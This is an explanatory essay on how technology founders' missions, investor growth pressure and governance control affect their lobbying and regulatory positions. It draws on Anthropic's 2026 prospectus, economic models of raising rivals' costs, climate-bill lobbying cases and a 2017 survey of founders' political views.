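# How Technology Founders' Missions and Growth Pressures Shape Their Dealings with Regulation

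## How a founder could affect regulation

Many founders still influence their technology companies long after the companies have grown large enough to interest lawmakers. These founders often declare a public purpose, take money from investors who expect a return, and then try to change the laws, permits and official standards that apply to their business. The declared purpose, the need to earn investors a return and the founder's private convictions could each explain what the company asks for, but whether its requests change the law is a separate question.

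A *founder* is a person who started a company and still holds formal or informal power over it. Investors and hired chief executives can have as much power, but they are not founders. A *stated mission* is the public purpose a company declares in its charter, its filings or its founders' writing, whether or not it guides anyone's conduct. Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, says its mission is to benefit humanity through responsible artificial intelligence, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

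*Growth pressure* is the push to expand fast that comes from investors, rivals, staff who own shares, and fixed costs. *Regulatory engagement* is anything a company does to affect the rules that apply to it. It includes lobbying, testimony, voluntary commitments, election spending, and openly defying a rule the company hopes to see changed.

### Where growth pressure comes from

Venture capital funds buy stakes in young companies, and about 65% of these deals return less than the fund put in, according to IMD's *Three key steps for CFOs in the AI era*. The profitable deals have to cover these losses. Othman (2020), in *What AngelList Data Says About Power-Law Returns In Venture Capital*, found that early-stage returns follow a fairly extreme power law, in which a few very large returns dominate the total.

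A hypothetical fund invests $5 million in each of 20 companies and wants to triple its $100 million. Thirteen companies return half their money on average, for a total of $32.5 million. Six double theirs, which adds $60 million. The last company must then return $207.5 million, or 41.5 times the investment. Nobody knows in advance which company that will be, so the fund wants all 20 to aim for that return. A founder who would happily run a modest, profitable business in three cities, and wait for a permit in each, does little to help the fund reach its target.

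A venture fund can survive without owning the next Google, but it still needs some companies that multiply in size. Cambridge Associates' *How Concentrated Is Value Creation in Venture Capital?*, using older data that begin in 1995, reports that deals outside each year's top ten produced most of the value on average. It also reports that investments returning at least five times the money accounted for 85% of the gains among each year's top 100 deals.

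Rivals also add pressure. Anthropic filed a prospectus in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus by the blogger thezvi, the company expects to lose to its competitors unless it builds AI that can improve AI, and it treats slowing down at the frontier as something the whole industry must do together. A company in that position has a reason to ask for a law, because the law would bind its competitors too. Rivals can also be investors. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, sell it computing power, resell its product and compete with it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*.

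Technology companies commonly pay employees partly in shares or in options, which give the right to buy shares later at a fixed price. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, has a disclosed holding of about 9.5 million shares, but Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* shows that only 153,960 of them are actual shares and the rest are options. Options are worth exercising only if the share price ends up above the fixed price. A rule that slows the company's growth therefore costs its employees money, including those who write its policy papers.

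Computing is the fixed cost that sets AI apart from earlier software businesses. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on it in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.3 billion. Less than a third of that spending went on serving customers, and most of the rest paid for training and research. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that the company's five biggest supply deals will cost about $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver, more than twice its annualized revenue in spring 2026. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts all long-term purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion. Anthropic owes much of this money whether or not it uses the capacity, so if a law held back a new model for six months, the company would lose the model's income for that time but still have to make the payments. It is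 in no immediate danger, since it had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, but it still needs to grow to meet its commitments.

A company under pressure to grow may oppose a rule that delays it, or support one that delays a smaller competitor more, so we can't predict its position from growth pressure alone. Economists have built formal models of when each response is likely.

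### Where a founder's power comes from

Growth pressure affects everyone in a company. Whether the founder can resist it, or impose a personal view of regulation on the firm, depends on who controls the firm.

A founder's most visible source of control is shares with extra votes. When the rocket company SpaceX went public in June 2026, outside investors bought shares with one vote each, while Elon Musk and a few insiders kept shares with ten. Musk owns about 42% of the company's equity but controls more than 80% of the votes (Adams and Ferreira, 2026, *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*). Such dual-class structures used to be rare in technology. Of the technology companies that listed in the United States, 18 of 261 had them in 2000, compared with 15 of 31 in 2025 (Ritter, 2026, *Initial Public Offerings*).

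At Anthropic, a single special share carries 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters, and a majority of the seven founders decides how to cast it. Each founder owns less than 4% of the ordinary stock and may sell or give away 98% of that holding before losing a say over the special share. Anthropic warns investors in the filing that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests.

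Extra votes clearly give a founder more power in office, but it's much less clear that they keep the founder there longer. Reuters' *Explainer-From Meta to SpaceX* (2026) reports that supporters of extra votes want to insulate visionary founders, while corporate-governance watchdogs fiercely object. Adams and Ferreira's data give only weak support to the fear that such founders become impossible to remove. Among founders who ran their company when it listed and later stepped down, those at dual-class firms left after 5.2 years on average and those at single-class firms after 5.4. Among firms still listed after seven years, however, the founder was still in charge at 75% of dual-class firms and 67% of single-class firms, which mildly suggests that founders with extra votes do stay longer. These comparisons are descriptive, and the gaps are small.

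A board seat gives a founder a say in hiring the chief executive and approving large decisions. In the same data, a founder sits on the board in 53% of the yearly observations of dual-class companies and 43% of those of single-class companies. A seat gives a founder less influence when someone else picks most of the directors. At Anthropic, an independent trust picks the majority, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains. The company is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a declared public purpose against shareholders' returns.

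Personal wealth lets a founder act without asking the board. At the $74 share price that Mint assumes, each Anthropic founder's holding is worth close to $18 billion. Even much smaller fortunes can influence a legislature. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, recounts how a wealthy real-estate developer with no technology company funded a ballot initiative on data privacy in California. Legislators feared that voters would approve it, so they rushed through their own privacy law in 2018 to preempt it.

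A founder's public standing is harder to measure. The Straits Times links swings in the share price of the carmaker Tesla to Elon Musk's social media posts. A founder whose posts get that much attention can put a bill in the news without hiring a lobbyist.

Finally, founders and their staff know things that officials do not. Dickinson cites a 2025 report in which the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's audit agency, found a severe shortage of federal staff with AI expertise. Dickinson argues that hiring experts would only partly close the gap, because outsiders still could not see how a company tunes its systems or how users behave. Dickinson uses this gap to argue against most technology-specific laws, but it could also be a reason to give governments better access to companies.

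It is unclear how far companies exploit this advantage. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 US government notices about AI. For comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and more law. This is evidence against the idea that companies overwhelm officials with technical material in public comments. The study does not cover private meetings, or knowledge that can't be cited because it is unpublished.

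### From belief to law

A founder's mission or money changes regulation only if the founder has a belief or an incentive, it shapes the company's position, the company acts on that position in its dealings with government, and that action alters a *governance outcome*. A governance outcome is a rule that officials pass, weaken, block or enforce, or a binding change in who controls a company.

| Link | What has to be true | Evidence that bears on it |
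|---|---|---|
| Belief or incentive | The founder holds a view on regulation, or stands to gain or lose by it | Surveys of founders; company filings on votes, investors and costs; formal models |
| Company position | That view or incentive decides what the company asks for | Policy papers and testimony; court records that contain internal messages |
| Action toward government | The company puts money, effort or a public promise behind the request | Lobbying and donation records; case studies |
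| Governance outcome | The result would have differed without the action | Experiments; interviews with policy experts; case studies that follow a bill through its drafts |

Evidence for one link between a founder's views and regulation does not establish the next. A survey can show that founders dislike a type of rule without showing whether their companies ever fought it. A lobbying record shows how much a company spent, but usually little about what the money achieved.

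The last link is the hardest to establish. Hacker and Pierson (2002), in *Business Power and Social Policy*, warn against inferring influence from a match between what a business wanted and what it got. The match may be luck, or the law may have shaped the preference, as when companies adapt to a law they once opposed and later speak well of it. Counting victories also misleads. Suppose a legislature chooses between two bills that both suit the industry, and the industry's critics get the one they dislike less. That would count as a win for the critics, although the important contest was over which bills reached the floor.

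Hacker and Pierson also describe how business can prevail without the third link. Companies exercise *instrumental* power through lobbying, donations and friendly appointments. *Structural* power comes from officials' fear that companies will invest elsewhere, so it requires no lobbying. Their main case is the United States before the Great Depression, when the states controlled social policy and employers could move across a state line. By 1929 only six states had passed old-age pension laws, and about 1,000 people nationwide were drawing pensions under them. Once the Depression shifted the decision to the federal government, the threat to move lost much of its force, and Congress passed the Social Security Act over considerable business resistance. A thin lobbying record can therefore mean either that a company has no influence or that it has enough structural power to hardly need lobbying.

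*Regulatory capture* occurs when regulation ends up serving the regulated industry at the public's expense. The economist George Stigler thought this was the normal result, and Dickinson largely agrees. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) are more neutral in *How Do AI Companies Fine-Tune Policy?*, where they treat industry participation as an important part of policymaking that can also lead to capture. Companies often have information that is needed to write a good rule. To show that a rule is captured, one would have to show that the public lost by it, not just that a company helped write it or likes it.

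### Why a request does not reveal its motive

Two hypothetical AI companies, Alder and Birch, could send a legislature identical letters for different reasons. Both letters ask for a law that would require $20 million of outside safety testing before anyone releases a powerful model. Alder's founders are very worried that their product could help someone start an epidemic. Birch's founders think such fears are silly, but they can easily afford the testing, and it would use up half of their nearest rival's cash.

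Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* is the classic account of how these motives combine. Baptists support laws that close bars on Sundays because they object to drinking, and bootleggers support the same laws because closed bars send them customers. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists. In Yandle's account the two motives belong to separate groups, but a single founder may well have both.

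A third possibility is that Cedar wants no law at all, expects a strict one to pass, and wrote the letter endorsing the $20 million version to head it off. Broockman (2012), in *The "Problem of Preferences"*, found this pattern in the history of Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. Shortly before Medicare passed in 1965, a representative of the National Association of Manufacturers said that industry could strongly support a major part of it. Archival records show that the association did not want the programme. Business groups had begun to praise limited alternatives once a broad law looked likely. Peter Swenson reads the same period differently. According to Chapin (2019), he found significant business backing for federal health programmes, and trade associations that opposed reform without strong support from their own members. On that reading, the associations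 made companies seem more opposed to reform than they were.

Broockman's remedy is to compare what an organisation tells different audiences, and how its requests change as a law becomes more or less likely. By this test, Cedar should go quiet once the strict bill fails, and Alder should describe the danger to investors in much the same terms as to senators. Another useful check is whether a founder keeps a view after it stops being profitable. Brookings' *A deeper look at Silicon Valley’s long-term politics* gives the example of Jared Polis, a technology entrepreneur who went on supporting charter schools as a congressman. The article also relies on interviews in which founders set out a coherent political philosophy, but this is weaker evidence because a clever opportunist could do the same.

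None of these checks is decisive. For example, if the legislature exempted small firms from the testing rule, Birch would lose its reason for wanting the law and would probably complain. But Alder might also complain, because a small firm's model can be dangerous too.

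## Models of when a company gains from being regulated

The example of Birch, the hypothetical company that wants a testing law because it would use up a rival's cash, draws on an old idea in economics. *The theory of economic regulation* (Stigler, 1971) argues that industries usually acquire the rules that govern them, and that those rules mostly work in their favour.

Stigler thought an industry would want to use the government's coercive power to get cash subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products (butter producers would like less margarine) or fix prices. He expected most industries to prefer blocking competitors to taking cash. US quotas on imported oil, for example, cost American buyers at least $5 billion a year. The oil industry would have found $2.5 billion in cash just as attractive, but refiners would have had to share it with everyone who opened a new refinery.

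Stigler's main evidence came from trucking. In the early 1930s railways were losing short-distance freight to trucks, and every state limited how large and heavy a truck could be. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. States tended to set stricter limits where the average rail journey was short and trucks therefore threatened railways most.

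This evidence is weaker than it looks. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that sparsely populated states may have both longer rail journeys and fewer people for a heavy truck to endanger, so a legislature that cared only about safety might have chosen much the same limits. Stigler's theory also does not easily explain why, within about a decade of its publication, the United States deregulated airlines, trucking and natural gas and passed environmental laws that industry opposed.

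The economist Sam Peltzman later proposed a milder version, in which regulators balance the interests of consumers and industry to win as much political support as they can. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports his point that a rule can improve safety and still reduce competition. Large drug companies can afford the US approval process far more easily than small ones, and the costs of the 2010 Dodd-Frank banking reforms led many smaller banks to close or sell.

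### A model with two firms

Stigler mostly asks what a whole industry wants, but companies in the same industry often disagree about regulation. When the US House of Representatives passed a bill in 2009 to cap carbon emissions and let companies trade permits, the aluminium producer Alcoa supported it, while its competitor Noranda lobbied against it and threatened to move to Mexico. Alcoa had long-term contracts for hydroelectric power that covered nearly 70% of its smelting. Noranda had one smelter and bought its electricity from a utility that burned almost nothing but coal.

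Kennard (2020), in *The Enemy of My Enemy*, built a model of such disagreements. Two firms sell an identical product, and each decides how much to make. The price is *a* minus their combined output, so the more they make, the less they get for each unit. A rule of strictness *r* adds *r*/F₁ to the first firm's cost per unit and *r*/F₂ to the second's, where F measures how well prepared a firm is. There are no other costs. Writing c₁ and c₂ for the two unit costs, the first firm chooses its output q₁ to maximise

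q₁ × (*a* − q₁ − q₂ − c₁).

If the first firm takes its rival's output as given, its best choice is q₁ = (*a* − q₂ − c₁)/2. The second firm reasons in the same way. Solving the two equations together gives q₁ = (*a* − 2c₁ + c₂)/3 and a market price of (*a* + c₁ + c₂)/3. Subtracting c₁ from the price gives the first firm's profit per unit, which turns out to be the same expression as its output. Its total profit is therefore that expression squared:

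profit₁ = (1/9) × (*a* + c₂ − 2c₁)², or equivalently (1/9) × (*a* + *r*(1/F₂ − 2/F₁))².

A stricter rule raises this profit only if c₂ is more than twice c₁. The rule raises the price by a third of the two firms' combined unit costs, and the first firm gains only if that increase is larger than its own unit cost. If its unit cost is 1 and its rival's is 2, the price rises by 1 and its profit does not change. With only two firms, at most one can gain.

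The table sets *a* at 12 and varies the unit costs.

| Unit cost, first and second firm | Output, first and second firm | Price | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 (no rule) | 4 and 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 1 and 3 | 4.33 and 2.33 | 5.33 | 18.8 | 5.4 |
| 1 and 1.5 | 3.83 and 3.33 | 4.83 | 14.7 | 11.1 |
| 2 and 1 | 3 and 4 | 5 | 9 | 16 |

When the costs are 1 and 3, the first firm earns more than it did without the rule, despite its new cost. Economists call support for a rule on these grounds *raising rivals' costs*. The firms' combined profit falls from 32 to about 24, and customers pay a third more. When the costs are 1 and 1.5, the first firm still has an advantage over its rival, but it earns less than it did without the rule and would rather not have it.

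The requirement that a rival pay twice as much applies only when there are two firms. In the supplementary materials to *The Enemy of My Enemy*, Kennard shows that with N firms, a firm gains if its rivals' average cost is more than N/(N − 1) times its own. The threshold is 1.25 with five firms and 1.1 with eleven, so a company in an industry with many firms needs only a small cost advantage to profit from a rule.

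It is harder for a firm to gain from a rule that doesn't cover all its competitors. Suppose the rule covers only three of the five firms because the other two produce abroad. Each covered firm then has two rivals whose costs rise, and it gains only if their costs rise on average by more than 2.5 times as much as its own.

### From a firm's interest to the rule

In the model, the firms try to change the rule before they compete. Each firm promises a policymaker a campaign contribution that depends on how strict she makes the rule, and she weighs the money against her own view of how strict it should be. A firm will pay up to what a change in the rule is worth to it, so the firm with more at stake lobbies harder.

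Suppose the policymaker's ideal strictness is 1, which would give the firms unit costs of 1 and 3. Suppose also that she puts a weight of 0.9 on policy and 0.1 on money. Kennard's formula gives a strictness of about 0.38 if only the second firm contributes and 0.6 if both do. The first firm's money makes the rule stricter, but it is still weaker than the policymaker wanted because the second firm stands to lose more than the first stands to gain. Someone who saw only the final rule might wrongly conclude that the first firm had failed.

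In Kennard's model, as the policymaker's own interest in regulation falls to zero, the firm that would gain from a rule stops contributing, while its opponent keeps paying to prevent one. So a company may stay silent about a rule it would gain from because it thinks the cause is hopeless. Kennard also shows that helping the badly prepared firm to comply can lead to a weaker rule, because its rival then has less reason to lobby for a strict one. A government that subsidised safety testing for small AI developers might therefore lose some large developers' support for mandatory testing.

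### The test on climate lobbying

Kennard tested the model on the 2009 climate bill. She counted a company as a supporter if it disclosed lobbying and publicly backed the bill. She estimated the bill's cost to a company's competitors from the share of them in places that relied heavily on coal power or had coal reserves. She started with 8,216 listed US companies, but missing data reduced the two main analyses to about 2,700 and 531.

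Companies whose competitors faced high costs were more likely to support the bill. An increase of one standard deviation in competitors' costs raised the probability of support by around 70%, from roughly 8 companies in 1,000 to 14. Kennard detected no action by most companies whose competitors faced high costs.

A company's own costs had no statistically significant effect. Kennard takes this as a sign that relative costs matter more than absolute ones. But the result fits poorly with her model, in which a firm's own cost should matter at least as much as its rivals' average cost. Poor measurement may explain it. Kennard located companies by their headquarters, and when she checked 100 of them, about 15% produced nothing near that address. Such errors would make the estimate of a single company's costs less accurate than an average over many competitors. She also warns that the results are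 only correlations.

Kennard's account of Xcel Energy, a Colorado electricity company, shows the mechanism more directly. Xcel opposed a renewable energy standard that the state's voters approved in 2004. It then discovered that the standard burdened its biggest competitors much more heavily, since their gas plants were older and less efficient. By 2007 Xcel was campaigning for a stricter standard. A new concern for the climate doesn't easily explain this change, because it would have had to coincide with Xcel's gain in market share. The case also shows that companies can misjudge their own interests, since Xcel had fought a rule that helped it.

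### Stricter rules on a company's own products

In 2002 the chemical company Syngenta sued the US Environmental Protection Agency for failing to ban a pesticide. Syngenta had once held the patent on the pesticide and been its only seller. *For Safety or Profit?* (Perlman, 2020) explains why a company might want a stricter safety standard for something it invented.

Once a patent expires, other companies can sell cheap copies. Suppose a company earns $1 million a year from an old pesticide that many others now make, and also sells a newer, patented one. If a ban on the old pesticide moves enough farmers to the new one to earn the company another $15 million, the company gains $14 million overall. The makers of copies have no other product to sell those farmers.

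The company can influence the regulator without bribery or much political power, because it knows more about its products than the regulator does. It can supply studies that support a product it wants to keep, and withhold them or send less favourable ones when it wants the product off the market. Even if every study is accurate, the company still misleads the regulator by choosing which facts to provide and when.

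Perlman examined how US limits on pesticide residue in food changed between 1996 and 2015. According to Princeton University's *Pesticide Companies Leverage Regulations for Financial Gains* (2019), she found that companies' financial interests explained a significant part of the changes, even after she accounted for each pesticide's main safety characteristics. In the companies' public petitions, she found requests for stricter standards on their less profitable products.

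This is better evidence than Stigler's truck limits because it includes the requests as well as the rules that followed. The stricter limits may still have been necessary, though. Older pesticides may have dangers that a short list of safety characteristics leaves out, and a company can profit from telling the truth about those dangers.

The companies also helped create the system they later used. In *How Precaution Begets Bias* (2023), Perlman shows that innovative companies were a major force behind rules requiring regulators to re-examine products already on the market, while the makers of copies opposed them. Each new review gives the company with the most data another chance to decide what the regulator sees, even though the rules sound like plain caution. In her earlier dissertation, *Precaution in the private interest* (2019), Perlman found that producers were as successful with international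 bodies as with national ones. This fits her explanation, because a company can take the same data anywhere but would struggle to have equal political influence everywhere.

AI developers have a similar advantage because they run many of the tests that reveal what their models can do. A developer could publish alarming results about a kind of model it no longer sells and say little about the kind it still sells.

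### Strategic and sincere support

Kennard and Perlman both describe companies that want the rule they ask for. Political scientists call such support *sincere*, meaning that the policy best serves the company's interests, not that the company acts from conscience. Xcel's support for the stricter standard was sincere in this sense. Support is *strategic* when a company backs a policy that goes against its interests because it expects something worse, as the hypothetical company Cedar did when it endorsed a mild testing law to head off a strict one.

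In the 1990s, large polluters were nearly united against climate regulation in the US. Electricity companies, oil companies and carmakers all belonged to the Global Climate Coalition, which helped turn the Senate against the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on emissions.

Energy companies' support for the bill to cap emissions appears to have been strategic. By 2009 Duke Energy and American Electric Power were supporting it, although coal made up nearly 70% of Duke's generation and 84% of American Electric Power's. They had good reason to expect some form of regulation, because the Supreme Court had ruled in 2007 that greenhouse gases counted as pollutants, and the Environmental Protection Agency said it would regulate them itself if Congress did not. The coal-heavy companies wanted free emission permits and opposed any plan to auction them. Several oil companies also supported the bill but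 stayed in a trade association that was working against it.

Exelon supported the same bill for a different reason. It generated more than 90% of its electricity from nuclear power and expected to gain the equivalent of 36% of its operating income. It also joined several other groups pressing for climate action. Its support looks sincere, as does the support of Pacific Gas & Electric, which left the US Chamber of Commerce to protest its opposition to regulating greenhouse gases.

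The two kinds of supporters responded differently when circumstances changed. American Electric Power, which still got about 70% of its electricity from coal, turned against the Obama administration's plan to cut emissions from power stations. But Dominion Resources, which had cut coal from 47.5% of its generation in 2006 to 15% in 2017, went to court to defend the plan. New technology had made gas, wind and solar power much cheaper, and earlier regulations had pushed companies to close old coal plants. Dominion now had assets that would gain from the plan.

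Strategic support can also turn into sincere support. Shell backed the 2009 bill when most of its interests weighed against it. Between 2007 and 2017, its gas production rose by 30% and its oil production fell by 5%. Gas emits less than half as much carbon as coal, so a moderate carbon tax would have led power companies to switch from coal to gas. Under President Trump, when there was little threat of federal regulation to head off, Shell, BP, ConocoPhillips and ExxonMobil helped found a group that promoted a tax starting at $40 a ton. Their motives were probably still mixed, because activists and lawsuits were also pressuring them. And if coal disappears, gas will become the dirtiest fuel on the grid, which would give these companies a reason to oppose the tax.

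A change in the law can therefore create its own supporters by leading companies to invest in ways that make the law profitable for them. But this way of sorting companies has a serious gap when applied to founders. Analysts infer a company's interest from its assets and then check whether its position matches. If a company supports a rule that would hurt it, they classify the support as strategic. They would therefore put a founder who accepted a loss out of conviction in the same category as Cedar.

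### Support that costs the supporter more

In Kennard's model, a founder who cares only about profit will support a rule if it would cost a rival more than twice what it costs the founder's own company. We can therefore learn almost nothing about a founder's mission from their support for such a rule.

When the rival's cost is higher than the company's but less than double, the company loses profit but gains market share. In the example with costs of 1 and 1.5, the company's profit falls from 16 to 14.7 while its share of sales rises from 50% to about 53%. A founder under growth pressure might gladly accept this trade, since investors in young companies often care more about market share than about this year's profit.

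When a rule costs the company more than its rival, the company loses both profit and market share. If the cost is 2 for the company and 1 for the rival, the company's profit falls to 9 and its share to 43%, while the rival earns 16 as before. Under the *costly-support test*, support for a rule is therefore better evidence that a company is acting on its mission when the rule costs that company more than its rivals.

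A founder's support for a rule is stronger evidence of a mission when a founder without one would be less likely to support it. Suppose a founder is equally likely to be driven by mission or by profit. If 90% of mission-driven founders and 80% of profit-driven ones would support a profitable rule, seeing a founder support it raises the probability of mission only from 50% to 53%. If 60% of mission-driven founders and 10% of profit-driven ones would support a costly rule, seeing support raises the probability to 86%. These percentages are invented, but the calculation shows why support for a profitable rule can be weak evidence of a mission.

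The test doesn't work in reverse, because a company with a sincere mission can also profit from the regulation it supports. Alder's founders may be terrified of an epidemic and also have the cheapest testing programme in the industry, perhaps because their fear led them to build it early. Still, profitable support isn't much evidence of a sincere mission.

A company can have a commercial motive for supporting a rule even when that support looks costly. It might lose $50 million to the rule but win $80 million in business from customers who now trust the company, or find it easier to hire researchers who care about safety. Public support is more convincing when the founder gets little publicity for it, but it is then also harder for outsiders to find.

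The company may also expect its position to improve. In an extension of Kennard's model, firms can spend in advance to reduce their compliance costs, and a firm that starts out worse prepared can overtake its rival if it can improve more cheaply. Supporting regulation could look costly in 2026 but be an investment in an advantage that arrives in 2028. The test therefore depends on the cost the founder expected at the time, which internal forecasts would show better than later results.

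Endorsing a bill that nobody expects to pass costs a company little. If a law would cost the company $100 million but has a 2% chance of passing, the expected cost of endorsing it is at most $2 million, and less if the endorsement hardly changes the odds. A company could spend more than that on advertising. The endorsement is better evidence that the company wants the law if it keeps supporting the bill as passage becomes more likely, or spends money and political favours to help it pass. Even then, the company may be trying to prevent a stricter bill, just as it may adopt voluntary commitments in the hope of avoiding any law at all.

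### Where the assumptions fit AI companies badly

Kennard assumes that regulation adds a cost to every unit a firm sells. A carbon price works like that, but safety testing usually does not. A company that must spend $20 million on testing before it releases a model pays the same amount whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. A fixed cost like this doesn't change how much a firm wants to sell, so it doesn't raise the market price. If each firm in the example had to pay a fixed cost of 5, each would produce as much as before but earn 11 instead of 16.

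A fixed cost helps a company only if it drives a competitor out or keeps one from entering. If the second firm ran out of money and closed, the first would have the market to itself, produce 6 units at a price of 6, and earn 36, or 31 after paying for the tests. Birch's plan depends on its rival closing, so its support makes sense if the rival is close to running out of cash. If the rival can raise another $20 million from investors, Birch has only added to its own costs. When applying the costly-support test to a fixed cost, it is therefore better to compare the cost with each company's resources than to compare unit costs.

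The basic model also assumes that no new firms can enter. When Kennard relaxes this assumption, even the firm with the higher compliance cost may want a rule that is just strict enough to keep a newcomer out. If the incumbents' compliance costs are 1 and 3 per unit, the rule can deter only newcomers that expect to pay more than about 1.33. An established AI company could therefore support a rule that favours its largest rival, because it is more worried about future competitors.

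AI models are not identical products either. Customers may pay more for the most capable one, and a company that releases it a few months before anyone else may win business that it keeps for years. For such a company, delay may be the most harmful effect of a rule. A three-month review would hurt a leader with a new model ready much more than a competitor still training one, even if both pay the same fee. Anyone applying the costly-support test to an AI bill would have to estimate how much a delay would hurt each company, and outsiders rarely know the release schedules.

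Kennard assumes that firms maximise profit in a single period. But AI companies spend heavily on models they have not yet released, and a founder with extra votes or a public-benefit charter can accept a loss more easily than most chief executives.

The model's most important omission for AI may be the possibility that the product goes wrong. Suppose that, without a rule, there is a 20% chance of an accident that frightens customers and cuts *a* from 12 to 6, reducing each firm's profit from 16 to 4. Each firm's expected profit is then 13.6. Suppose also that a rule would prevent the accident but cost the first firm 0.5 per unit and the second 0.25. The first firm would earn about 14.1 under the rule, more than it would expect to earn without it, despite paying twice as much per unit as its rival. Its support for the rule would therefore pass the costly-support test even if it had no mission.

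## Surveys of what technology founders believe about regulation

In Kennard's model, a company's preferences depend on its costs, so the model cannot represent a founder who opposes a rule on principle. Researchers can survey founders about their beliefs, including beliefs about industries where they have no money at stake. The most detailed such survey is in *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra, 2019). The paper examines whether technology founders share *predispositions*, which are lasting values or attitudes, such as trust in markets, that shape a person's views on many policies.

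### The 2017 survey

The researchers drew their sample from people listed as founders or chief executives in 2013 on Crunchbase, a professionally run database of people in the technology industry. They tested questions on small groups, registered their predictions, and then approached 4,245 people who had not taken part in the tests. In the last week of February 2017, 691 of them, or 16%, replied. The researchers excluded 88 who were neither US citizens nor US residents, which left 603.

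The most common kind of respondent was a millionaire who had founded a technology company with about 100 employees and still ran it. The median respondent's company had raised well over $1 million in venture capital. Together, the companies had raised more than $19.6 billion, or roughly $30 million per respondent, which suggests that a minority had raised far more than the rest. Companies that had closed were underrepresented, but weighting the answers to correct for this did not change the results.

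In the same week, the researchers put the same questions to 1,152 political donors, many of them in the top 1% by amount given, and to 1,636 members of the public.

Most of the founders surveyed were Democrats. About 75% had supported Hillary Clinton in 2016 and 9% Donald Trump. They also favoured policies that would cost them money: 83% supported higher taxes on incomes above $1 million, and 82% supported universal health care even if it meant raising taxes. But 82% thought it was too hard to fire workers, and 70% thought the government should not regulate Uber as strictly as taxis. They differed most from their party on labour unions, with 74% of founders wanting unions to lose influence, compared with 18% of Democratic donors.

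One question asked respondents to choose among four combinations of policies.

| Should the government tightly regulate business, and tax the wealthy to fund social programmes? | Technology founders | Democratic donors | Republican donors | Democrats in the public | Millionaires in the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate and redistribute | 17.9% | 62.6% | 2.8% | 53.8% | 31.8% |
| Redistribute only | 60.1% | 34.7% | 20.9% | 36.3% | 30.3% |
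| Regulate only | 2.8% | 1.2% | 1.6% | 6.0% | 9.1% |
| Neither | 19.3% | 1.5% | 74.7% | 3.9% | 28.8% |

Founders were the only one of these groups in which a majority wanted redistribution without tight regulation. Including those who opposed redistribution, nearly 80% of founders rejected tight regulation. But because the question used the word "tightly," a founder who wanted moderate rules would have had to choose the same answer as one who wanted none.

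These views do not make founders libertarians. Only 23.5% agreed that they would like to live in a society where the government provided nothing but defence and police, compared with 68.4% of Republican donors. Among Democrats in the general public, 43.8% agreed, although most of them also favoured tight regulation, so some people may have agreed without thinking much about what such a government would no longer do.

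### Principle or self-interest

A founder who opposes regulating Uber may be acting on principle or just defending the technology industry. To separate these motives, Broockman and colleagues randomly split each sample in half. One half judged whether Uber's surge pricing, which raises fares when many people want a ride, was fair, and the other half judged florists who raise their prices on a holiday. Among founders, 93% thought Uber's pricing was fair and 96% thought the florists' was. Among the public, only 43% of Democrats and 51% of Republicans thought surge pricing was fair, and majorities of both thought the florists' pricing was unfair.

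This is good evidence that founders' tolerance extends beyond technology companies. But it can't rule out that self-interest adds to that tolerance, because with 96% approving of the florists, approval of Uber could hardly be higher. The question also doesn't quite measure views on regulation, since a founder could think florists may charge what they like on Mother's Day and still want the government to inspect aircraft. Every founder also sells something, so a general rule that sellers may set their own prices suits them all.

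In another experiment, the researchers asked about regulation directly. Respondents rated their agreement, from 1 to 4, with the statement that government regulation of business does more harm than good. For some, the researchers replaced "business" with the name of an industry. The averages below are sums of the estimates in the researchers' regressions.

| Regulation of ... does more harm than good | Technology founders | Democratic donors | Democrats in the public |
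|---|---|---|---|
| business | 2.61 | 1.67 | 2.58 |
| the technology industry | 2.89 | 2.13 | 2.77 |
| the financial industry | 2.11 | 1.35 | 2.38 |
| the pharmaceutical industry | 2.24 | 1.59 | 2.48 |

Founders objected more to regulation of technology than to regulation of business in general, as self-interest would predict. But the difference was even larger among Democratic donors, most of whom presumably had little to gain. It was 0.09 points larger among founders than among Democrats in the public, with a margin of error of about 0.27 points either way, so the experiment does not rule out a moderate effect of self-interest.

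The answers about finance fit the researchers' argument less well. Founders were more accepting of financial regulation than ordinary Democrats were, although someone who dislikes regulation in general should also dislike it in banking. Founders' answers on technology and finance differed by 0.78 points, twice the difference among ordinary Democrats. Perhaps founders thought the 2008 financial crisis had shown why banks need rules, or perhaps they found it easy to accept rules for somebody else's business. The difference was just as large among Democratic donors, which counts somewhat against the second explanation.

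Founders and ordinary Democrats gave almost identical answers when the question named no industry, so founders stood out on this item only in comparison with Democratic donors.

The researchers got a more precise estimate by asking whether regulation should increase, stay the same or decrease in six fields. Three were technological (drones, self-driving cars and internet data) and three were not (finance, health insurance, and oil and gas). They scored the answers 0, 0.5 and 1, so that a higher score meant more opposition, and estimated

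opposition = 0.200 + 0.083 × *founder* + 0.053 × *technology* + 0.012 × *founder* × *technology*.

Here *founder* is 1 for a founder and 0 for a Democratic donor or a Democrat in the public, and *technology* is 1 for the three technological fields and 0 for the others. The last term, an interaction, measures how much more founders' opposition rises than other Democrats' when a rule would affect the technology industry. Founders were 0.083 points more opposed than other Democrats outside technology and 0.095 points more opposed within it. If founders cared only about protecting that industry, 0.083 would be close to zero and the interaction, 0.012, would be much larger.

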